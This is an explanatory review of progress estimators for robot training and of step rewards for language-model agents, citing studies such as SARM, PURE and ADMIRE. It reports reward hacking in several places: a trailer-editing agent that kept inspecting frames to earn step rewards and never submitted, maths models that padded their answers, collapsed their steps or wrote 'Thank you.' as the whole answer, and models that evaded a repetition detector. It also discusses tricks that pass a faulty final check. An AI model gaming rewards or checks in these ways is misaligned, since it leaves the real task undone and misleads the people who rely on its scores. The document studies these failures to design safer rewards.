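A robot that folds a T-shirt has no convenient list of true events, so researchers train a model to estimate its progress from camera images. A simple way to label the training videos is by elapsed time, with 0 for the first frame and 1 for the last. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works badly for folding because some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so a fully flattened shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

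SARM uses stages to make the labels consistent. People mark where each stage starts and ends in the recordings. Software then calculates the average share of the total time that each stage takes, and gives the stage that share of the progress scale. The averages for 500 recordings were:

| Stage | Share of time | Progress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
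| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

A flattened shirt now always gets 0.35. Within a stage, the label rises at a steady pace from the start to the end:

progress = (total share of earlier stages) + (share of this stage) × (fraction of this stage's time that has passed).

A frame halfway through flattening gets 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.225. One network learns to recognise the stage, and a second uses that result to estimate progress within it.

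Chen and colleagues tested their estimator, SARM, on 36 episodes from a real robot, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. SARM classified 35 correctly, while ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from elapsed time, classified 27 correctly. In one failed episode, the robot had almost finished folding a shirt when it crumpled it and then placed it in the corner. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, but SARM did not.

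This test comes closer to measuring exploitation than a success rate does, because it shows whether the estimator would reward a failure. But the robot in those episodes had learned by imitation and was not trained to raise SARM's estimates. An agent trained directly on the estimates might find failures that look more like successes.

### When the robot pauses or drops something

SARM's labels still assume steady progress within each stage. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup, carry it to a shelf and put it down, and carrying covers 0.2 to 0.8 on the progress scale. In one recording, carrying takes 20 seconds. The robot gets halfway in 4 seconds, stands still for 4, then drops the cup, which rolls back to where the robot started. The robot takes 4 seconds to fetch the cup and the last 8 to carry it all the way to the shelf.

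| Time | Situation | Steady-pace label | Label by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | Halfway to the shelf | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 8 s | Still halfway, after the pause | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 12 s | Back at the start with the cup | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 20 s | At the shelf | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The steady-pace labels add 0.12 for the pause and another 0.12 for dropping the cup and fetching it. One such recording would do little harm because the estimator learns from many. But if the people controlling the robot usually pause just before the shelf to line up the cup, the estimator may learn to count standing still there as progress.

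Chen and colleagues leave out recordings with serious mistakes. They also add clips whose last few frames run backwards, so that the model learns to lower its progress estimate as well as raise it. Without these clips, SARM classified 30 of the 36 episodes correctly instead of 35, because it overestimated progress in failed episodes.

Giving every stage an equal share has a different drawback, because it ignores how long each stage takes. With five equal stages, a flattened shirt counts as 60% finished, although on average 65% of the work time remains. Grabbing the shirt would earn as much as folding it, which takes eleven times as long. With discounting, the agent has a stronger incentive to do the quick early stages than the long fold. Shares based on time avoid this, but they don't reflect how much each stage matters, so putting the shirt in the corner is worth 0.10 regardless of how important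 its final position is.

### Labels for lost progress

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels setbacks explicitly. One task is to assemble a model aeroplane in nine subtasks, each worth one ninth of the total progress. A robot that has completed six subtasks and is halfway through the seventh, inserting a screw, has progress of 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, its progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and rises again when it makes another attempt.

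To produce these labels, people mark the end of each subtask and two kinds of bad execution. "Suboptimal" means the robot is doing poorly but has not lost progress, for example when it holds the screw at the wrong angle, and the progress label then rises more slowly. "Regressed" means the robot has physically lost progress, and the label for the current subtask returns to 0.

In a study with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without changes, compared with 76% when people scored progress directly. The new method took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and direct scoring took 2.6. Marking only the ends of subtasks took 1.1 minutes, and reviewers accepted 96% of those labels, but they would miss the dropped screw. Acceptance also shows only that an annotator followed the instructions.

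Grana learned from 200 mostly short tasks. On 50 new tasks, its error was 20.7% lower than the best competing model's. This comparison probably favours Grana somewhat, because the same rules produced its training labels and the test answers. Cao and colleagues also report that policies succeeded more often when training gave more weight to recorded actions with more estimated progress. They evaluated prediction error and task success, which don't directly measure exploitation.

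The formula assumes that earlier subtasks stay complete when the current one fails. That is reasonable for a wing that is already in place, but not for the dropped cup, because dropping it undoes "pick up the cup" as well as part of the carrying. With three equal subtasks, the label would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 when it should fall to 0. The estimate is correct only if the model selects "pick up the cup" again.

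### Credit for steps that never happened

A progress estimate can also give credit for earlier steps that the robot skipped. If Grana selects the eighth of nine subtasks, its estimate is at least 7/9, or 0.78, even if the wing is missing. SARM does the same, because recognising a late stage adds the shares of all earlier stages. Its input is the first frame of the episode and eight frames from roughly the last eight seconds, so it can account for something the robot did a minute ago only if the result is still visible.

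For a T-shirt this is usually enough, since a shirt can't look neatly folded unless someone has folded it. But suppose the coffee robot carries a cup with a lid. When the robot enters the office, the picture is the same whether or not it filled the cup. A stage classifier that recognises "arriving at the office" would give almost full progress for an empty cup.

Using a classifier to choose the stage from recent images removes much of the protection that ordered stages gave against detector errors, because one false report of the last stage is enough to skip the earlier ones. A designer can restore the protection by storing which stages the robot has completed and advancing only when the next stage in order is detected. But a missed detection can then leave the record stuck at an early stage.

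Cao and colleagues describe two other systems that handle stages differently. RoboMeter moves through subtasks proposed by a vision-language model and uses its own predictions of success to decide when to advance. This keeps the subtasks in order, but a false prediction can still complete each one. PRM4RL, a progress reward model for robot control, uses generated functions that read the simulator's state to find the current subtask and the progress within it. These functions can use exact positions, and a person can read them. But if one language model writes both the subtasks and the functions, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, it might omit "fill the cup" from the list and then measure progress by the distance to the office, a mistake that only checking the cup itself would reveal.

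### Training robots on the estimates

The safest use of a progress estimate is probably to choose which human actions to imitate. SARM does this by comparing the estimate at the start and end of each short segment of a recording. Segments where the estimate rises a lot get full weight in training, segments where it rises less usually get less weight, and segments where it falls get none.

With 200 hours of recordings, a robot trained this way folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. When every segment counted equally, it folded the flattened shirt once and the crumpled one never. With ReWiND's estimates in place of SARM's, it folded the flattened shirt 6 times and the crumpled one 3 times. Success meant a neatly folded shirt in the corner, so a robot that fooled the estimator without folding the shirt would not have passed. But these robots could only copy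 what people had done, so they had little opportunity to discover new ways to fool it.

Ignoring lost progress makes sense for imitation, because recovering from a mistake is worth copying. Using the same rule to reward a robot that chooses its own actions would recreate the problem of the circling bicycle. The robot could unfold a sleeve without penalty, then earn reward by folding it again.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, went further by letting robots learn from their own attempts. SARM2 covers many tasks with one model, so it replaces task-specific stages with 21 common types of movement and a category for everything else. A second network uses the movement type to estimate how much of the episode remains. Its labels are based on elapsed time over the whole episode, the method SARM was designed to avoid. The researchers chose these labels because they are easier to use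 with attempts of different lengths. Reversed clips and human labels for about 100 robot attempts partly compensate for the drawbacks of using elapsed time.

On recordings from ten tasks, SARM2 had an average squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.036 for ReWiND and 0.093 for RoboMeter without extra training. The paper's headline 80% reduction roughly matches the comparison with general-purpose models, but the reduction relative to ReWiND is 44%. A low error on human recordings doesn't show that the estimator detects a robot's failures. In a separate test on robot attempts, SARM2 scored 0.83 for folding shorts and 0.67 for cleaning a whiteboard, on a scale from −1 to 1.

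The robots then went through three rounds of practice. All versions started from the same policy and differed only in the source of the reward and the resulting attempts. The table shows the number of successful trials.

| Reward during practice | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Success recorded by a person | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
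| RoboMeter, with extra training | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

This is a useful comparison between an outcome reward and progress rewards, because the final score didn't depend on any of the estimators. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result for crumpled shorts to the difficulty of learning from a single reward that comes after about three minutes of flattening. With only 12 trials, the drop from 4 to 2 could easily be chance, but the gap between 2 and 8 is harder to explain that way.

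Success kept improving in later rounds. It should have stalled or fallen if the robots had learned to fool SARM2, so serious exploitation is unlikely on these two tasks. The training method also made exploitation harder by including a reward for the result of the whole episode and penalising large departures from the original policy. Removing those two safeguards and practising for many more rounds would be a stronger test, especially if people then watched the failed episodes with the highest estimated progress.

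## Rewarding the intermediate steps of language-model agents

A language-model agent can take dozens of steps before anyone can judge its result. Training can reward that result alone, or add process rewards for the steps. Several recent experiments tracked step scores and final results separately, so they can show whether an agent's step scores rise while its results get worse.

### Editing film trailers

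In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, described training an agent to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. The tasks are of four kinds, which follow the order of an editor's work:

- choosing the right shots from a pool that also contains unused footage
- putting the chosen shots in order
- deciding where each shot starts and ends (the rough cut)
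- adding dialogue, music and transitions (the fine cut)

Each task starts from the correct result of the earlier stages, so mistakes don't carry over. The researchers trained the agent on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It could look at frames, measure sound and run commands for up to 100 turns, where a turn is one message from the model, including any tool calls. Training consisted of 50 updates, and for each one the agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks.

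With an outcome reward alone, every turn of an attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, an attempt that scores 0.5 gives a credit of +1 to all its turns, including the useless ones. The process reward adds a second term:

credit for a turn = outcome credit + λ × process credit.

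To calculate the process credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn three times as 1, 0 or −1. Software averaged the three scores and compared the average with those of the other attempts at the same turn number. The weight λ was 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the final results of the rough and fine cuts. The table shows test scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four attempts at each task. An attempt was cut off if it reached its turn or text limit.

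| Training | Choosing shots | Ordering shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| With process reward, faded to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

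With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising throughout training, while the outcome score fell after update 30. The resulting agent used 82 turns per attempt, compared with 45 for the agent trained on outcomes alone, and made three times as many tool calls. It kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before submitting anything. At choosing shots, it did worse than the untrained model and about as well as selecting every shot in the pool, which would score 0.478.

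The agent earned more reward for its steps but produced worse trailers. Most of the steps would have looked sensible individually, since a careful editor looks at more frames and checks earlier decisions.

The agent may have stopped finishing partly because of the judge's instructions. A turn earns 1 if it finds new and relevant information, but 0 if it is a routine file operation or an honest status update. A message that hands in finished work probably counts as a status update. Suppose that at turn 20, six of the eight attempts inspect another frame and earn 1, while the other two hand in their work and earn 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so handing in the work gets a process credit of −1.6, or −0.8 after multiplying by λ. Unless the outcome credit is above 0.8, training makes finishing at that point less likely.

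The instructions also penalised repetition only if the agent ran exactly the same command and got the same result three turns in a row. An agent could avoid the penalty by looking at a slightly different frame each time. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest more generally that inspection and long reasoning helped early in training, and the agent later overused them.

### Fading out the step reward

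The last version in the table started from the fixed-weight agent as it was after update 20. Over the next ten updates u, the weight fell to zero according to

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³.

By update 25 it was down to 0.06, and from update 30 the agent trained on outcomes alone. This agent still inspected many more frames than the agent that had never received process rewards, but usually finished.

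Almost 90% of the overall advantage of rewarding intermediate steps over rewarding only the outcome came from one kind of task, the fine cut, which took the outcome-trained agent 65 turns on average. The other three kinds took that agent between 32 and 38 turns, and on two of them the outcome reward alone did slightly better.

Long tasks may benefit more because they mix good and bad turns. In the untrained model's attempts at the fine cut, the step judge rated 17% of turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 9% to 12% bad on the other tasks. Giving every turn in a successful fine cut the same credit therefore reinforces many mistakes.

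The two versions with process rewards were identical up to update 20, so the difference between them arose afterwards. But the researchers trained each version only once. They also saw the outcome score fall in the fixed-weight run before choosing when to fade the reward in the other. A designer without a trustworthy outcome score would not have known when to fade it.

The gain on the fine cut also depends on one judge, a Gemini model that supplied both the outcome reward in training and the test score. That task has no mechanical measure of quality, and Zhao and colleagues report no ratings from human viewers, so the agent may have partly learned to make what this model scores highly rather than better cuts. The evidence of reward hacking with a fixed weight is firmer, because software scored the choice and order of shots by comparing them with the released trailer.

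### Adding up step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a faster collapse when they trained models to solve maths problems. A reward model, trained on human judgments of individual steps, scored each step of a written solution, with steps separated by blank lines. They credited each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards, as is standard in reinforcement learning, and training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training.

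To see what the sum rewards, suppose step scores range from −1 to 1 and the reward model scores planning slightly higher than calculation.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of planning, no solution | 0.8 each | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Correct solution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Solution with a mistake in step 4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, −0.6, −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
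| "Thank you." | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Summing the rewards gives ten steps of planning more than twice the value of a correct solution. It also assigns credit badly within the faulty solution. The first planning step gets 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.3 and the second gets 0.5. The third step, a correct calculation, gets −0.3 because of the mistake that follows it. Training therefore makes planning more likely and calculation less likely.

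Cheng and colleagues observed this behaviour. In one answer, the model listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression, including which identities to use, but never worked out the value.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the score of the worst step. In the faulty solution, each of the first four steps gets −0.6 and the last gets 0, so planning is no longer rewarded when the answer goes wrong. To do this with ordinary training code, they multiply each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T is 0.1, and add up the results, so that the lowest score dominates. For the faulty solution, the sum is −0.59, close to the true minimum of −0.6.

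Under this rule, ten good steps score no higher than one, so the model gains nothing by padding its answer. It even has a small incentive to be brief, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. But in the table, planning without solving still scores 0.8 and the correct solution only 0.6.

The other two exploits that Cheng and colleagues found involved very few steps. In one, the model stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into a single step. The researchers traced this to the average they subtracted when calculating credit, which penalised answers with more steps because it was computed per step. To avoid this, they computed the average per token (a short piece of text) and divided by the fixed maximum length of an answer. In the other exploit, the model wrote only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The reward model's score for a step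 doesn't depend on whether more steps follow, so a harmless opening gets a good score even if it is the entire answer.

PURE delayed this last exploit but did not prevent it. With step rewards alone, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, but at update 270 the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step reward rose. The same thing eventually happened in every experiment that used only step rewards. The best version saved during training averaged 49.3% on the five tests, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers.

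The researchers then gave the system the correct final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Adding this small outcome reward kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%. Nearly all of the advantage over using final answers alone came from one of the five tests, where the score was 82.5% rather than 60%. The combined reward also had the highest average with two other models, so it probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

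An outcome reward did not always prevent a collapse either. In one run with both kinds of reward, the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards. At update 361, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the final check accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers treated such solutions as wrong, the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

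### Milestones for phone and shopping agents

A list of milestones offers a limited number of rewards, whereas a judge can find something to praise in almost any turn. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADMIRE, a method that uses milestones to train agents that operate phone apps. ADMIRE starts with an attempt that passed the final check. A language model lists its key points, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. To reach a milestone, the agent must take an action whose description closely matches the next item on the list. Because the match depends on how the action is described, a click that had no effect could still count.

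ADMIRE rewards successful and failed attempts differently. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward, so detours earn none. In a failed attempt, every step earns the fraction of milestones reached, with a bonus for the steps that reach one. Suppose milestone rewards have a weight of 0.5 and a failed attempt reaches three of four milestones. Apart from the bonuses, each of its steps earns 0.375, while each step of a successful attempt earns at least 1. An attempt that fails late therefore earns more than one that fails early, but less than one that succeeds.

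On AndroidWorld, a test with real phone apps, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 44.0% of tasks with ADMIRE, 39.7% with an outcome reward alone and 36.2% with a process reward. On the hardest tasks, the rates were 19.0%, 9.5% and 14.3% respectively. These percentages fit 4, 2 and 3 successes in 21 tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Fading the weight of the milestone rewards made little difference for the phone agent, whose success rates did not fall when Zheng and colleagues kept the weight constant. The video-editing agent did need the weight to fade. A plausible reason is that the phone agent can reach each milestone only once per attempt, while the editing agent could always inspect another frame.

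*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights each milestone by how often the attempts that reach it succeed. The agent makes eight attempts at a household task in a text game or at a purchase from a simulated online shop. Suppose four attempts succeed, and all four are among the five that reach the state "holding the clean mug". The success rate from that state is 80%, compared with 50% overall, so it counts as a strong milestone. A hallway that all eight attempts cross has a success rate of 50% and gets less weight. States that only failed attempts visit can become traps, and the agent loses reward for approaching them. MileGPO also checks whether a step brings the agent closer to the goal and whether it led to success more often than other actions from the same state.

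These corrections turned out to be necessary. The table compares success rates for the same underlying method with and without them.

| Version | Unfamiliar household tasks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by success | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| All corrections | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Milestones with equal weights did slightly worse than no milestones, even though they came from successful attempts. Many states in a successful attempt contribute little to its success.

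Qian and colleagues note that their rule lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. It rewards the agent for getting closer to a milestone but doesn't take the reward back when the agent moves away. The same mistake made the bicycle go in circles, although the penalty for traps and the comparison of actions from the same state should make such loops less attractive.

### Does success have to come first?

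A stricter rule would reward steps only if the whole attempt succeeds. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend making credit for steps depend on final success, to stop agents from exploiting the step rewards. In their method, iStar, a second model learns from pairs of better and worse attempts. A step earns a reward if this model assigns it a higher probability than the agent's previous version did.

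Their evidence comes from the same simulated shop, where an agent given only an outcome reward succeeded in 76.6% of purchases. When the researchers added the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating credit, the rate rose to 81.3%. When they calculated credit separately for each kind of reward and then added the results, it rose to 89.1%.

This supports calculating the credits separately, but it doesn't test their recommendation, because iStar also adds the two:

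credit for a step = outcome credit + α × step credit.

When α = 1, a step with a credit of 1.5 in a failed attempt with a credit of −1 gets a total credit of 0.5, so training makes that step more likely. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often agents earned high step rewards in failed attempts. Each figure also comes from a single run.

Cancelling all step rewards in failed attempts would stop an agent from earning reward for attempts that look good but fail. But it would also remove the help that step rewards give to an agent that rarely succeeds. Of the changes that Zheng and colleagues tried, removing the reward for partial progress in failed attempts hurt ADMIRE's performance most.

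### Subgoals written in advance

ADMIRE, MileGPO and iStar all use completed attempts to learn which steps to reward. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (March 2026), Wang, Gooding and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write subgoals for web tasks from the task description and the current page. If the task is to locate the college where a television series was filmed, the subgoals might be to identify the college on Wikipedia and then find it on a map.

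A checker marks which subgoals an attempt has completed, and a network learns from these marks to estimate progress. Its training labels rise linearly between subgoals, as in some robot progress estimators. At each step, the agent receives a reward of α times the change in estimated progress. Going back and forth between two pages therefore adds no net reward, apart from the effect of discounting.

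An agent can still collect reward for a failed attempt that looked nearly finished. If the progress score rises from 0 to 0.9 and the attempt then fails, the agent keeps 0.9α. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra reward leaves the final objective unchanged. The proof for potential-based shaping supports this only if the progress score returns to 0 at the end of every episode, which it doesn't here. With a small α, success still earns much more than near-success, but an agent that rarely succeeds could learn to collect the smaller reward.

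The method raised the success rate of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. WebRL, an earlier training method that doesn't use subgoals, reached 35.1% with the same model.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well completing the subgoals matched real success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, because agents often found another way. If agents were rewarded only for completing the list, about one in five rewards would go to a failed attempt and 40% of successful attempts would get no reward, so the list is useful as a guide but would make a poor final check.

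### When the final check is wrong

These repairs use a final check to correct the step rewards, so they depend on that check being right. If it isn't, an agent could pass it without completing the task, as the NetHack agent did when it ate a yellow mold and hallucinated the Oracle.

ADMIRE would count this attempt as a success. Its language model might list "yellow mold eaten" as a milestone, and later attempts would earn reward for each part of the trick. ADMIRE also updates its milestones when the agent finds a more efficient route, and a trick is often shorter than the real task, so the updates could favor the trick.

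Suppose three of eight attempts in MileGPO pass the check, all using the trick. Every attempt that reaches the hallucinating state then succeeds, compared with 37.5% of attempts overall, so MileGPO would treat that state as a very strong milestone. It could treat the staircase down to the real Oracle as a trap, because only failed attempts use it. With iStar, the second model would also learn to prefer eating the mold, because every successful attempt used the trick.

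Subgoals written in advance would be less affected. A list based on the task description would probably include going down several levels, which the agent never did. An attempt that passes the final check but completes hardly any subgoals is therefore worth inspecting. Inspecting every attempt that misses a single subgoal would be less practical, since 40% of successful web attempts did so.

Wang and colleagues' method doesn't use the subgoals this way. Its progress network learns only from attempts that passed the final check. During training, a learned model performs that check, so an attempt it wrongly passes could still distort the progress estimates.

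Zhao and colleagues faded the process reward to zero, which left only the outcome reward to guide the rest of training. If the outcome judge has a loophole, the agent has 20 updates in which to find it. Keeping a small process reward might help if the step judge detected the exploit, but it could also bring back the endless inspection. None of these studies put a known fault into the final check, so we can only predict how much each method would suffer.

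### The Horcrux paper's 34% reduction

The 2025 Horcrux paper reports 34% less reward hacking when the system divides a task into 12 to 25 steps. The experiments used small models in the style of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, with 1,000 training and 50 test samples.

With only 50 test samples, a 34% reduction is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose each sample was tested once with decomposition and once without, and 25 showed reward hacking without it. A 34% reduction would lower that number to 16 or 17. If decomposition had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still appear in roughly one comparison in twelve. If only 10 samples showed hacking without decomposition, the reduction would be to 6 or 7, and a difference at least that large would appear by chance in about one comparison in three.

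The researchers also call the link between the number of steps and reward hacking correlational. Tasks that divide naturally into 12 to 25 steps may differ from other tasks in length or difficulty, and either could affect how often a model cheats. Small models of this kind can't carry out the long sequences of tool calls in which the video-editing agent learned to keep inspecting frames. The figure justifies a larger experiment that divides the same tasks into different numbers of steps, but it is weak evidence of how current agents would behave.
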